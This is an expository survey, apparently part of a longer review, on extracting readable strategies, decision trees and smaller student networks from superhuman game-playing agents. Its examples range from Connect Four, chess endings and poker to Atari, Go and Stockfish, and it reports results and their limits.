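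Both sets of rules are short. The tactical list covers threats on the next move or two, while Allis's rules cover which player will eventually have to fill which square. That often decides the game when the board is nearly full.

A solution can also be highly compressed without being readable. Garrido Merchán mentions that the solution of checkers uses a 237-gigabyte database covering 39 trillion positions. That is about a twentieth of a bit per position, but a person could learn almost nothing from reading the file.

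### Chess endgames

Retrograde analysis has also produced complete tables for chess endings with few pieces. With king and rook against a lone king, there are 175,168 legal positions with the stronger side to move, and a forced mate takes at most 16 moves. With king and queen, there are 144,508 such positions, and a forced mate takes at most 10 moves.

Garrido Merchán's networks for these endings follow short lists of priorities: checkmate if possible, avoid stalemate, and otherwise confine and approach the enemy king. They don't look ahead. The queen network found every mate in one, and it never lost the queen unnecessarily or allowed an avoidable stalemate. But it won only 9% of 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the most awkward reply. In the other games, it reached the move limit, which was three times the length of the longest forced mate. The rook network won 0.57% of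 its games and lost its rook for nothing in more than half of them.

Each of the queen network's moves counted as correct because the position was still winning afterwards, but the network failed because it made too little progress towards mate. In endings like this, researchers also need to count the moves remaining until mate. The queen network's choice reduced that number in only 39% of positions, and the rook network's in 7%.

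Despite these failures, the endings may still have a short strategy. Beginners learn to win with king and rook from about a page of instructions. They confine the enemy king to a shrinking box, bring up their own king, and check that the rook is safe. This method can take more than 16 moves and often doesn't choose the fastest move in the table, but it wins. It requires a little looking ahead, which the networks could not do. Garrido Merchán found that the same kind of hand-written evaluation, combined with a search of one move by each side, beat the corresponding network in every game.

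Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, use the same trade-off to produce readable plans. Their method divides an ending, such as king and queen against king and rook, into stages with different objectives. It learns a separate way of evaluating positions for each stage, and a search uses these evaluations to choose moves. Sadikov and Bratko wanted play that reaches its goals reliably, as a human expert's does, even if it takes more moves than necessary.

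*Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2009) aims to produce material for teaching the difficult ending of king, bishop and knight against king. Tables of perfect play already existed, but the paper describes extracting knowledge from them, by hand or automatically, as extremely difficult. Its partly automatic method combines search with argument-based machine learning, in which an expert explains why particular examples have the answers they do and the program learns rules consistent with those explanations.

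A complete table of best play gives the learner unlimited error-free examples, which no superhuman agent can offer. If people still have to supply concepts to get a teachable strategy from the table, then poor data or an imperfect agent cannot be the only obstacle to simplifying Go or full chess.

The tables can also show how much of a surrogate's error comes from the agent it copies. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) uses three- and four-piece tables to count the mistakes of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source AlphaZero-style program, with and without search. A researcher who fitted a surrogate to Leela could subtract the inherited mistakes from the surrogate's total.

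### A small poker game

In poker, a player whose bets always reveal the strength of their hand is easy to beat, so good strategies make some choices at random. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Computers can find near-equilibrium strategies for some full-size versions of poker, but people can't read the result. For one version of Texas hold 'em, the calculation needed about 17 terabytes of storage.

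In *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016) looked for readable rules in a much smaller game. Two players each put in $0.50 and receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. The first player can bet any amount from $0 to $3 in steps of $0.10. The second player then calls or folds, and if they call, the higher card wins.

When every card is equally likely, the first player's equilibrium strategy is to bet $1.80 with a 10 and progressively less with a 9, 8 and 7. The player never bets with a 3, 4, 5 or 6, always bluffs with a 1, usually for $1.80, and bluffs about a third of the time with a 2. Because the player uses the same bet sizes with the weakest cards as with strong ones, the opponent cannot tell from the size of a bet whether the card is weak or strong.

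The right proportions change with the cards each player is likely to hold. Suppose the first player has a 10 or a 1 with equal probability and the second always has a middle card. The first player should then bet $3 with every 10 and with three-quarters of the 1s. An opponent who calls risks $3 to win $4, the bet plus the $1 already in the pot. Since the first player bets with three 1s for every four 10s, calling breaks even on average, and the opponent cannot gain by always calling or always folding.

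Ganzfried and Yusuf wanted rules that a person could use without knowing the card probabilities in advance. They generated 100,000 versions of the game with random card probabilities and computed an equilibrium for each. They trained decision trees with 3 to 20 levels on 64,000 of these solutions and tested them on another 16,000. Error fell with each extra level, but the number of nodes grew exponentially. A three-level tree has at most eight outcomes and fits on an index card, while a 20-level tree can have about a million.

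The error measures how much betting probability the tree puts on the wrong bet sizes and how far those sizes are from the right ones, so a bet of $1.70 instead of $1.80 is a small error. It measures fidelity, and the tree with the lowest error may not be the strongest. The lowest errors came from trees that predicted the strategy for each card separately. Ganzfried and Yusuf had warned that separate predictions might not balance bluffs against strong hands, which would make the strategy highly exploitable, meaning a well-chosen opponent could win a lot against it.

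They also tried copying the solution of the most similar game in memory. This gave low error even with a fairly small collection of solved games, but they doubted whether it counted as understanding. A player would also have to work out which stored game was closest.

Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, later used machine learning to find a single rule that people could apply easily. They report a significant improvement over the best previous rule, but that comparison does not measure how far the new rule falls short of equilibrium play.

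### Go on boards of growing size

Nobody can compute perfect play on a full-size Go board, but researchers have proved theorems about Go on n-by-n boards of any size. In *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980), Lichtenstein and Sipser proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-hard. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

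In their proof, Lichtenstein and Sipser construct positions in which Black has almost surrounded a huge group of white stones. White can escape only through a maze of narrow corridors. White chooses the direction at some junctions and Black at others, and a player who ignores the corridors loses within a few moves. They can arrange the maze to represent any logical formula of a certain type, so that Black wins exactly when the formula is true. Deciding who wins these positions is therefore as hard as deciding which of these formulas are true.

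J. M. Robson later proved that Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete, as Wolfe notes in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*. This places it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no method can solve all cases in polynomial time. The proof does not apply to rules that forbid players to recreate any earlier position.

Under the Japanese rules of Go, no fast method can tell who is winning in every position on every size of board. A short program using retrograde analysis could, but its running time would become impossibly long as the board grew.

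For rules that choose moves without judging the position, the conclusion depends on an unproven assumption. If a fast rule always found a best move, a computer could determine the winner by playing the rule against itself. The game might be extremely long, but the computer would need to remember only the current position and the move count. Most theorists believe that solving an EXPTIME-complete problem takes more memory than that, so they would not expect such a rule to exist.

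The theorems describe how difficulty grows with board size, and any single size could be an exception, so they leave open whether a short, fast strategy exists for the 19 by 19 board. Lichtenstein and Sipser note that a large enough table could in principle contain a winning strategy for the standard board. They also say their result does not directly apply to play from an empty board, because their difficult positions are artificial. In six-column Connect Four, Black can secure at least a draw by following the two rules, without having to judge arbitrary positions. The theorems also concern perfect play, while a surrogate for AlphaGo would only have to play as well as AlphaGo.

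### What makes a strategy compressible

Garrido Merchán's exception tables allow a rough comparison between games. The exceptions are the positions his networks had to store individually to play perfectly.

| Game | Positions | Exceptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three heaps of up to 7 | 512 | 0 | 0% |
| Connect Four, 4 columns by 5 rows | 104,399 | 751 | 0.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 1.8% |
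| Othello, 4 by 4 | 45,387 | 2,537 | 5.6% |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 by 2 | 4,095 | 556 | 13.6% |
| Wythoff's game, two heaps of up to 7 | 64 | 57 | 89% |
| King and queen against king | 144,508 | all | 100% |
| King and rook against king | 175,168 | all | 100% |

The number of positions does not explain the differences. The small Connect Four board has about 25 times as many positions as the Dots and Boxes board but needs only a third more exceptions. In Dots and Boxes, it is sometimes better to leave a box uncompleted and gain a longer chain later, so a list that always takes the box gets these positions wrong.

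Wythoff's game shows how much the result depends on the concepts available. It is Nim with two heaps and one extra move, taking the same number of counters from both. The positions to leave for the opponent are 1 and 2, 3 and 5, 4 and 7, and so on. The nth pair is n times the golden ratio (1.618…) and n times its square (2.618…), both rounded down, so a person with a calculator can play perfectly. Garrido Merchán's networks could not express this formula with the concepts they had, so they had to store nearly every position. The 89% reflects those concepts much more than the difficulty of the game, and better concepts might shrink the other tables too, including those for the chess endings.

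Garrido Merchán concludes that his method works when one check of the current position is enough to choose a move, and fails when good play requires a long plan. The evidence for the second claim is thin, since both failures are chess endings with similar rules. A long game also need not require a long plan. Nim with many heaps can last for dozens of moves, but the player never has to look beyond the next one.

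Nim and six-column Connect Four have short strategies because the player can maintain a useful property throughout the game, which is even totals in Nim and control of certain squares in Connect Four. The player can check the property on the current board and restore it after any reply. Keeping it to the end guarantees a win in Nim and at least a draw in Connect Four. The rook ending has a weaker version, because the player can measure progress by the shrinking box but still has to look ahead to keep the rook safe. In the small poker game, the general pattern is easy to describe, but the correct proportions depend on the cards each player is likely to hold.

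Nobody has found such a property for a whole game of Go or chess. David Wu explains move 37 as a matter of overall judgement, which gives little reason to expect one for Go. However, Zhou and Riis's agents played Nim against themselves without discovering the even totals. If researchers fail to find a short strategy in an agent's games, the game may have none, or the researchers and the agent may lack the concept needed to express it.

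## Decision trees and programs extracted from agents in small games

Most experiments on extracting readable strategies use simple video games and control tasks. In these, researchers can supply suitable concepts in advance, such as a ball's position and speed, and then measure how well a small model built from those concepts plays.

### How VIPER builds a tree

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the game's state, such as "Is the ball in the left half of the screen?" Each answer leads to another question or to an action. Questions and actions both count as nodes, so a tree with one question and two actions has three nodes.

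VIPER, the extraction algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, fits such a tree to a trained agent in six steps:

1. The agent plays some games, and the algorithm records each state along with the agent's action.
2. The algorithm gives each recorded state a weight, V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions. This is the expected reward that the worst action would lose.
3. It draws a training sample from the recorded states, picking each with a probability proportional to its weight.
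4. It fits a tree to the sample with CART, a standard method that adds one question at a time and always picks the question that best separates the actions.
5. The new tree plays some games. The algorithm looks up the agent's action for every state the tree reached and adds these examples to the record.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, and the algorithm returns the tree that did best in testing.

In Pong, a simple video version of table tennis, the weight should be low while the ball is moving away, because the player still has time to correct a wrong paddle movement, and high just before the ball arrives. If the worst action loses 0.05 points in one state and 1 point in another, the second state is 20 times as likely to enter the training sample.

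When an agent has a policy but no estimate of Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each action in its place. The weight then reflects how strongly the agent prefers some actions to others, which may differ from how much a wrong action would reduce the expected return.

### Pong, cart-pole and a running robot

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Agent's reward |
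|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The trees earned a perfect score in cart-pole, toy Pong and Atari Pong, and kept about 96% of the agent's reward in half-cheetah. In cart-pole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and the maximum reward is 200. Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, and the reward is the number of steps the ball stays in play, up to 250. In Atari Pong, a reward of 21 means winning every point. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot with no maximum score.

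The Atari Pong agent worked from screen images, whereas Bastani and colleagues gave the tree hand-made features: the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. The result shows that a tree can play perfect Pong once somebody has found the relevant objects on the screen, but not how the network finds them.

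Weighting the states made the trees much smaller. DAgger, which counts every disagreement equally, needed 7,967 nodes to reach 21 points in Atari Pong, while VIPER needed 769. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20.

A tree with 769 nodes contains 384 questions. None of the Pong trees was more than 16 levels deep, so a person could trace any one decision in a minute or two, but few people would learn a strategy from reading the whole tree. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check for faults, which doesn't require trees that people can easily understand.

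The 31-node tree for toy Pong kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in all 50 test games, but a theorem prover then searched the possible starting states and found one from which the tree could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed the fault, and the prover confirmed that the repaired tree never loses from any permitted starting state.

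The original network did not have this fault, so anyone who studied the tree instead would have reported a false weakness in the network, even though both had perfect scores. The proof for the repaired tree also does not apply to the network, which may have other faults. Bewley similarly objects to using VIPER's trees to prove things about the agent, because the tree and the agent may meet different states.

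### Mario and driving

Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) fitted soft decision trees to a network that played a Mario platform game. Each node in a soft tree applies a filter to the input and gives each branch a probability, whereas a node in an ordinary tree sends the input down one branch.

Bewley reports that as the soft trees grew, their reward levelled off at about 30% below the agent's. Adding a seventh level doubled the size of the tree but brought no improvement. The trees were trained only to match the agent's actions in the agent's own games, so a larger tree could become a better copy without playing any better. The tree may also have been the wrong kind of model for the game, and this experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

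A follow-up by Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021), changed both the training examples and the goal. When the agent rated several actions about equally, the method could use any of them, which reduced the number of rules. It then adjusted the rules to perform well in the game itself.

The driving experiment comes from *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020). Eleven simulated vehicles shared a track with junctions, and each chose one of five levels of acceleration. The researchers fitted a very large tree to a controller's choices, then cut it back in stages. Bewley later reported that the largest trees agreed with the controller on more than 99.9% of unseen examples, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

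This is weaker evidence about trained agents than it first appears, because the researchers wrote both controllers by hand. One was a decision tree with 39 end points, so another tree could copy it exactly. Failures were also rare. Over a wide range of sizes, the trees averaged one or two crashes or stalls in up to 100,000 time steps when copying one controller, and three or four when copying the other. "Twice as good" could therefore mean a difference of one or two failures. Bewley and colleagues suggest that smaller trees may change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly, but they did not test this.

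The choice of features mattered much more. The method did almost as well when choosing from 308 candidate features as when given the six that one controller used. Another tree, which received the distance, angle, speed and heading of nearby vehicles but nothing about junctions, could not drive safely.

### Limits of the tree and limits of copying

One way to separate the two explanations is to find the best possible tree of a given size without copying an existing agent. Vos and Verwer (2023) did this for 13 small problems in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, limiting each tree to at most seven questions in three levels and eight end points.

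One method turns the search for a decision tree into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables represent the test at each node and the action at each end point. Other variables represent how often the player takes each action in each state. A solver looks for the values that give the highest expected reward. If it finishes, it proves that no tree of the same size can do better.

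Vos and Verwer compared these trees with VIPER trees of the same depth. VIPER copied a policy that was already optimal, so a poor result could not be due to mistakes by the agent. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the best score any policy can achieve, however complicated. The solver had up to two hours per problem.

| Problem | States | VIPER's tree | Directly optimised tree |
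|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack, simplified | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| FrozenLake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

XOR is a small version of the parity problem in Nim. The right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, so neither condition helps on its own. CART adds questions one at a time, so it is unlikely to start with either. A perfect tree with at most seven questions exists, but VIPER did not find it.

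In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so an attempt to go up may move the player left or right instead. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand side of the grid. VIPER used part of its small tree to copy the optimal policy there, although the tree never reached that area. This left too few questions for the left-hand side, where the tree sent the player into holes. The directly optimised tree used its questions on the squares it visited.

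These scores roughly separate the causes of VIPER's shortfall. Its FrozenLake tree fell 0.81 short of the optimum, while another tree of the same depth fell only 0.32 short, so at least 0.49 of the shortfall came from the copying method. The rest came from the size limit, or from the solver running out of time before it found a better tree.

The directly optimised trees came close to the optimum in 8 of the 13 problems. They can also be much smaller than trees that copy the optimal policy exactly. In a navigation problem on a 5 by 5 by 5 grid, the exact copy needed 68 questions, but a tree with only seven questions earned the same reward.

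The direct method is already impractical for tic-tac-toe. The problem needed 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, and after two hours the solver's best tree was still worse than VIPER's. The method also needs a list of every state and the probabilities of what follows each action. Connect Four has trillions of positions and Go has far more, so this approach cannot currently find the best small tree for either game.

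### What trees lose when they shrink

Another way to look for a readable tree is to prune a large one. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, first fitted trees with up to 1,024 end points to agents for control tasks. Their main method then counts visits to each node during a run, removes a batch of the least-visited nodes and runs the task again. If the reward falls too far, it restores the nodes and tries removing half the batch. It also merges neighbouring branches that give the same action.

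The repeated testing is necessary because some rarely visited nodes were essential for a high reward. An emergency rule may apply in only one game in a hundred but decide that game, and pruning by visit count alone would remove it.

In most tasks, the reward fell gradually as the tree shrank and then dropped sharply. The results for a simulated lunar lander were less regular:

| End points | Average reward | Share of the agent's reward |
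|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 end points scored much better than the one with 121, but rewards varied greatly between attempts, with standard deviations from about 90 to 160, so part of the difference may be luck. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes improves play by removing branches that fitted chance patterns in the training data.

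Even the full trees performed much worse than the agents in the harder tasks. In half-cheetah, the agent scored 8,898 and the tree 5,023, or 56% of the agent's score. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the tree kept 46%. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree had kept 96%, but their agent was less than half as strong, and their tree had nearly five times as many end points. The comparison is rough because the sizes and methods differed, but it suggests that a tree can keep nearly all of a moderate agent's performance and much less of a stronger one's.

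Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's readability by its number of end points, and they did not test this measure on people. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure features, which is a serious problem when the agent works from images.

### Surrogates for Atari agents that see the screen

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) fitted surrogates to agents for two Atari games. In MsPacman, the player collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. In RoadRunner, the player runs from a coyote and collects seed.

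A neural network first reduces each screen to 16 numbers. The method then calculates Shapley values, which divide the credit for the agent's choice among those numbers. It groups states with similar Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions, and for each pair of clusters picks one state about halfway between them. It labels these boundary states with the agent's actions and fits the surrogate to them. The surrogate therefore learns to play MsPacman, which has nine actions, from only 36 examples, and RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, from only 153.

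How often a surrogate agreed with its agent was a poor guide to how well it played. In MsPacman, a logistic regression, which uses formulas to give each action a probability, agreed with the agent in 82.9% of states but played poorly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree agreed with a different agent in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly more than that agent. The game, the agent and the type of surrogate all differed, so many things could explain the contrast.

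In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) offer a cleaner comparison. They dropped the boundary states and fitted surrogates to every state the agent reached in 1,000 games. They also added LunarLander, in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. The table gives each surrogate's reward as a percentage of the agent's. DQN, PPO and A2C are three standard methods for training agents.

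| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

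For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%. The tree earned less than half of the agent's reward, while logistic regression earned almost twice as much as the agent, so the surrogate with higher agreement was the worse player. Since a simple formula outscored the agent by so much, the agent was probably not very good, and the formula cannot be a faithful account of how the agent played.

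Linear regression failed because it treated the actions' numeric labels as quantities. If the evidence is evenly divided between actions 2 and 4, the model may choose action 3, which could be unrelated to either. The failure therefore has little to do with how complicated the agents' strategies were.

The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each took the same action in every recorded state. A tree with a single leaf copied their moves perfectly and kept their full strength, but these agents had hardly any strategy to preserve.

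The Atari trees that kept almost all of the reward are also harder to read than they might seem. The paper prints trees with only three levels, but the scores come from the full trees. The trees test unnamed outputs of a neural network. In the MsPacman example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Qian and colleagues used a language model to explain this path in English, but the explanation repeats the same comparisons and does not mention a ghost or a pellet.

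The LunarLander tree is easier to follow because its features are physical quantities. One path checks the craft's vertical speed and rotation and fires the main engine if the craft is falling quickly, a rule that a pilot could agree or disagree with.

### Testing the trees on readers

Both papers include a study of human readers. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 participants. Participants saw states from MsPacman with a decision tree and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. After four questions, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

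The test measures whether people can follow a tree, which only requires comparing numbers, such as whether 6,910 is greater than 6,695, and taking the correct branch. Someone who had never seen MsPacman could answer every question correctly and learn nothing about when to chase a ghost or run from one. A better test of understanding would have participants predict the agent's move in a new position or play the game themselves.

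The questions in the ReShap study also seem to be about a different tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. The MsPacman tree in the earlier SILVER paper splits on those three features at thresholds of that size, whereas the example tree in ReShap uses features 7, 11 and 13, with thresholds below 21. Even if participants answered well, the result might not apply to ReShap's trees.

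### Programs

A decision tree is a very restricted kind of program. The trees that CART builds normally compare one feature with a fixed number in each test, so some simple rules take many tests to express. A Pong player might use the rule "if the ball is to the left of the paddle, move left", which compares two changing positions. If a tree can only test whether the ball is left of point 10 or the paddle is left of point 12, it may need dozens of tests to approximate that comparison. Some of the 769 nodes in the Atari Pong tree may exist for this reason.

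A program can compare the positions of the ball and paddle directly, or a researcher can give the tree the distance between them as a new feature. Wythoff's game was a more extreme case of the same problem, since one formula replaced an almost complete table of exceptions.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces INTERPRETER, a method that converts agents into compact tree programs. The paper reports that these programs match the original agents across a range of tasks. People can also edit the programs, which the paper demonstrates by correcting unwanted behaviour in Atari games. Bastani and colleagues were similarly able to fix the fault they found in the toy Pong tree by adding one question, without retraining a network.

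However, more expressive languages are harder to search. Bastani and colleagues note that neural networks outperformed the policies from an earlier program-synthesis method even on cart-pole. Their own three-node tree, which is a program with one "if", got a perfect score on cart-pole. Since a good short program exists, the earlier method's weak result was probably a failure to find one.

### What carries over to Go and Dota 2

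The successful trees in these experiments chose from few actions: two in cart-pole, three in Pong and 18 in RoadRunner. If each leaf of a binary tree gives one move, a three-level tree can give at most eight different moves, too few for the nine squares in tic-tac-toe. A Go player can choose from up to 361 points or pass, so a tree for Go needs at least 362 leaves to include every move. Such a tree has at least 723 nodes, nearly as many as the Atari Pong tree.

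A researcher can avoid this limit by having the tree score one candidate move at a time, using features such as "captures a stone" or "connects two groups", and playing the highest-scoring move. Board size then matters much less, but the method depends even more on having the right features.

Pong and cart-pole also have maximum scores that many different policies can reach. A tree can play less precisely than the agent and still return every ball, so both can score 21 points despite differing in skill. Go has no such limit on how strong an opponent can be, and a small weakness that does no harm against one opponent may lose the game against a better one.

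Actions also take longer to show their results in Go than in Pong. A badly placed paddle in Pong loses the point as soon as the ball arrives, while the value of a shape in Go may depend on the next 50 to 100 moves, according to David Wu. The agents in these experiments also chose actions directly from a policy or from Q-value estimates, whereas AlphaGo also uses search to choose its moves.

Dota 2 adds hidden information and teammates, so the visible state may not be enough to explain an action. A decision tree for Dota 2 would need features that summarise past events and what opponents are likely to be doing out of sight.

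These differences are good reasons to expect small trees to lose much more performance in Go or Dota 2, but none of these experiments measured the loss. A tree's poor play may also be due to the extraction method, since VIPER failed on FrozenLake and XOR even though a much better tree of the same depth existed. The method that found those better trees could not finish on tic-tac-toe, so it cannot yet be used to check whether a better tree exists when an extracted one plays Go badly.

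## Smaller networks trained to copy superhuman chess and Go players

For chess and Go, the best evidence about simplified copies comes from students, which are neural networks trained to copy a stronger player. A student is usually smaller than the original, plays without searching ahead, or both. It is no easier for people to interpret than the original, so it explains nothing by itself, but it shows how much playing strength remains with fewer weights or no search.

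A readable surrogate usually doesn't use search and is much smaller than any student network. If a network with millions of weights loses a lot of strength without search, a short rule list without search will probably lose more.

This comparison does not set a strict upper limit on how well readable models can play. A short rule can beat a large network when the game has the right structure, as Bouton's rule does in Nim. A student may play badly because of its training data or design rather than its size. A readable model could also use search, which most of these students lack.

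### How search improves on the network's first choice

The sum that AlphaGo uses to decide which line to explore next belongs to a family of formulas called PUCT. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a version for an AlphaZero-style chess program. At each position s, the search follows the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + 1.5 × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

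As in AlphaGo's sum, Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability under the policy network, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. Here Q ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and N(s) is the total number of search lines that have passed through the position.

Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to a move that wins a pawn and 10% to a quiet defensive move. The pawn capture looks good at first, but after a few dozen lines the search finds a dangerous reply.

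| Move | P | Tries (first 4 lines) | Q | Score | Tries (first 100 lines) | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the pawn | 0.60 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Defend | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

After four lines, the search still follows the pawn capture. The defensive move has no results yet, so its Q is a cautious starting estimate. After 100 lines, the defensive move has the higher score and the search turns to it. If the averages stay the same, after 1,000 lines the search will have tried the defensive move about 730 times and the capture about 270 times. The program plays the move it has tried most often, so it defends, whereas the same network without search would have taken the pawn.

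The counts also serve as training data. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela Chess Zero's policy network learns to predict the share of lines that the search gave to each move. In the example, it would learn to give the defensive move 73% and the capture 27%. The policy network of an AlphaZero-style program is therefore already trained to imitate the program's own search.

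### Go: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's 2016 AlphaGo paper compared two policies trained to predict human experts' moves. The deep policy network chose the expert's move in 57.0% of test positions and took about 3 milliseconds per move. The rollout policy, which AlphaGo used to play positions out quickly to the end of the game, was a linear formula over small patterns of stones. It chose the expert's move in 24.2% of positions but took only about 2 microseconds per move.

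The paper also found that small gains in the policy network's accuracy produced large gains in AlphaGo's strength. These figures show that a linear formula over local patterns was much worse than a deep network at copying human players, but they don't measure how well a simple model can copy a superhuman one.

In a 2017 paper, DeepMind reported AlphaGo Zero's strength with and without search. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching. The 2,130-point difference implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although nobody could measure such a small chance directly.

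The raw network was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui 5–0, which had a rating of 3,144. A network that never looks ahead can therefore have much of a professional's strength, but AlphaGo Zero needed search to play far beyond that level.

### Copying Stockfish without search

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known chess network trained to copy a superhuman engine. Its training data came from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess website. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single computer about 8,680 days.

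The student receives a position and one possible move, and predicts the win percentage Stockfish would give that move. To play, it does this for every legal move and chooses the one with the highest prediction. It never examines the opponent's replies. The table gives the results for three sizes of student and for Stockfish under the 50-millisecond limit.

| Player | Agreement with Stockfish | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
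|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million weights | 64.2% | 85.5% | 2,007 |
| 136 million weights | 68.5% | 92.1% | 2,224 |
| 270 million weights | 69.4% | 93.5% | 2,299 |
| Stockfish 16 | 100% | 99.1% | 2,706 |

These figures come from the paper's first version. In the revised version, the largest student solves 95.4% of the puzzles and Stockfish's rating is 2,711, but the student's rating is unchanged. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not close the gap to Stockfish and do not know whether larger networks would.

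With a gap of about 400 points, the largest student would score about 9% against its teacher. In a game where the student makes 40 moves, 69.4% agreement implies that about 12 of them differ from Stockfish's choice. The theoretical bound Tε guarantees nothing at that rate, yet the student still plays well. Most of its deviations must therefore do little harm, at least on average.

Braun's results also show that 70% agreement does not necessarily mean poor copying. When his network searched 600 lines per move, it chose the same move as it did with 10,000 lines in only 72.4% of positions. A strong program can therefore disagree with a more thorough version of itself almost as often as the student disagrees with Stockfish.

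The student's serious mistakes were rare. Ruoss and colleagues asked strong chess players to review its games, and they found that in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder could explain the result. They also noticed that the student often sacrificed pieces to expose the enemy king, sometimes when Stockfish evaluated the sacrifice as unsound. In one game, the student strongly favoured a rook capture and rated its own position as better, contrary to Stockfish's evaluation. After the next move, the student's evaluation changed to match Stockfish's, so a short search might have found the error in advance.

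When several moves have a predicted win percentage near 100%, the student may switch between winning plans and never complete one. Garrido Merchán's queen-ending network had a similar problem. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues checked the position with Stockfish whenever the top five moves were all above 99%, and played Stockfish's preferred move if its evaluation agreed. The published rating therefore partly reflects moves chosen by search.

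### What the student copies

Most surrogates for small games are trained on the agent's chosen actions. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether chosen actions are the best training target. They trained three small networks on 40 million examples each. One predicted Stockfish's best move, one predicted its evaluation of each position, and one predicted its evaluation of each move. Both networks trained on evaluations were about 250 Elo stronger than the one trained on best moves, so they would score about 81% against it.

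The best move alone does not show whether the second choice was almost as good or would have lost the game. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would recover most of the difference. A weak surrogate fitted only to actions may also have lost information that a different training target would have kept.

A stronger teacher made little difference. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 0.5 seconds per evaluation instead of 0.05, a student with 9 million weights matched its choices in 63.0% of positions instead of 62.2%, while the student's puzzle score fell from 84.0% to 83.3%. At that size, the student or its training limited the result. This fits the idea behind the claim by Andrulis and colleagues, which is that once a simple model reaches its limit, it gains nothing from a better agent and so preserves a smaller share of the agent's strength.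 However, the experiment measured puzzles and agreement, not strength in games.

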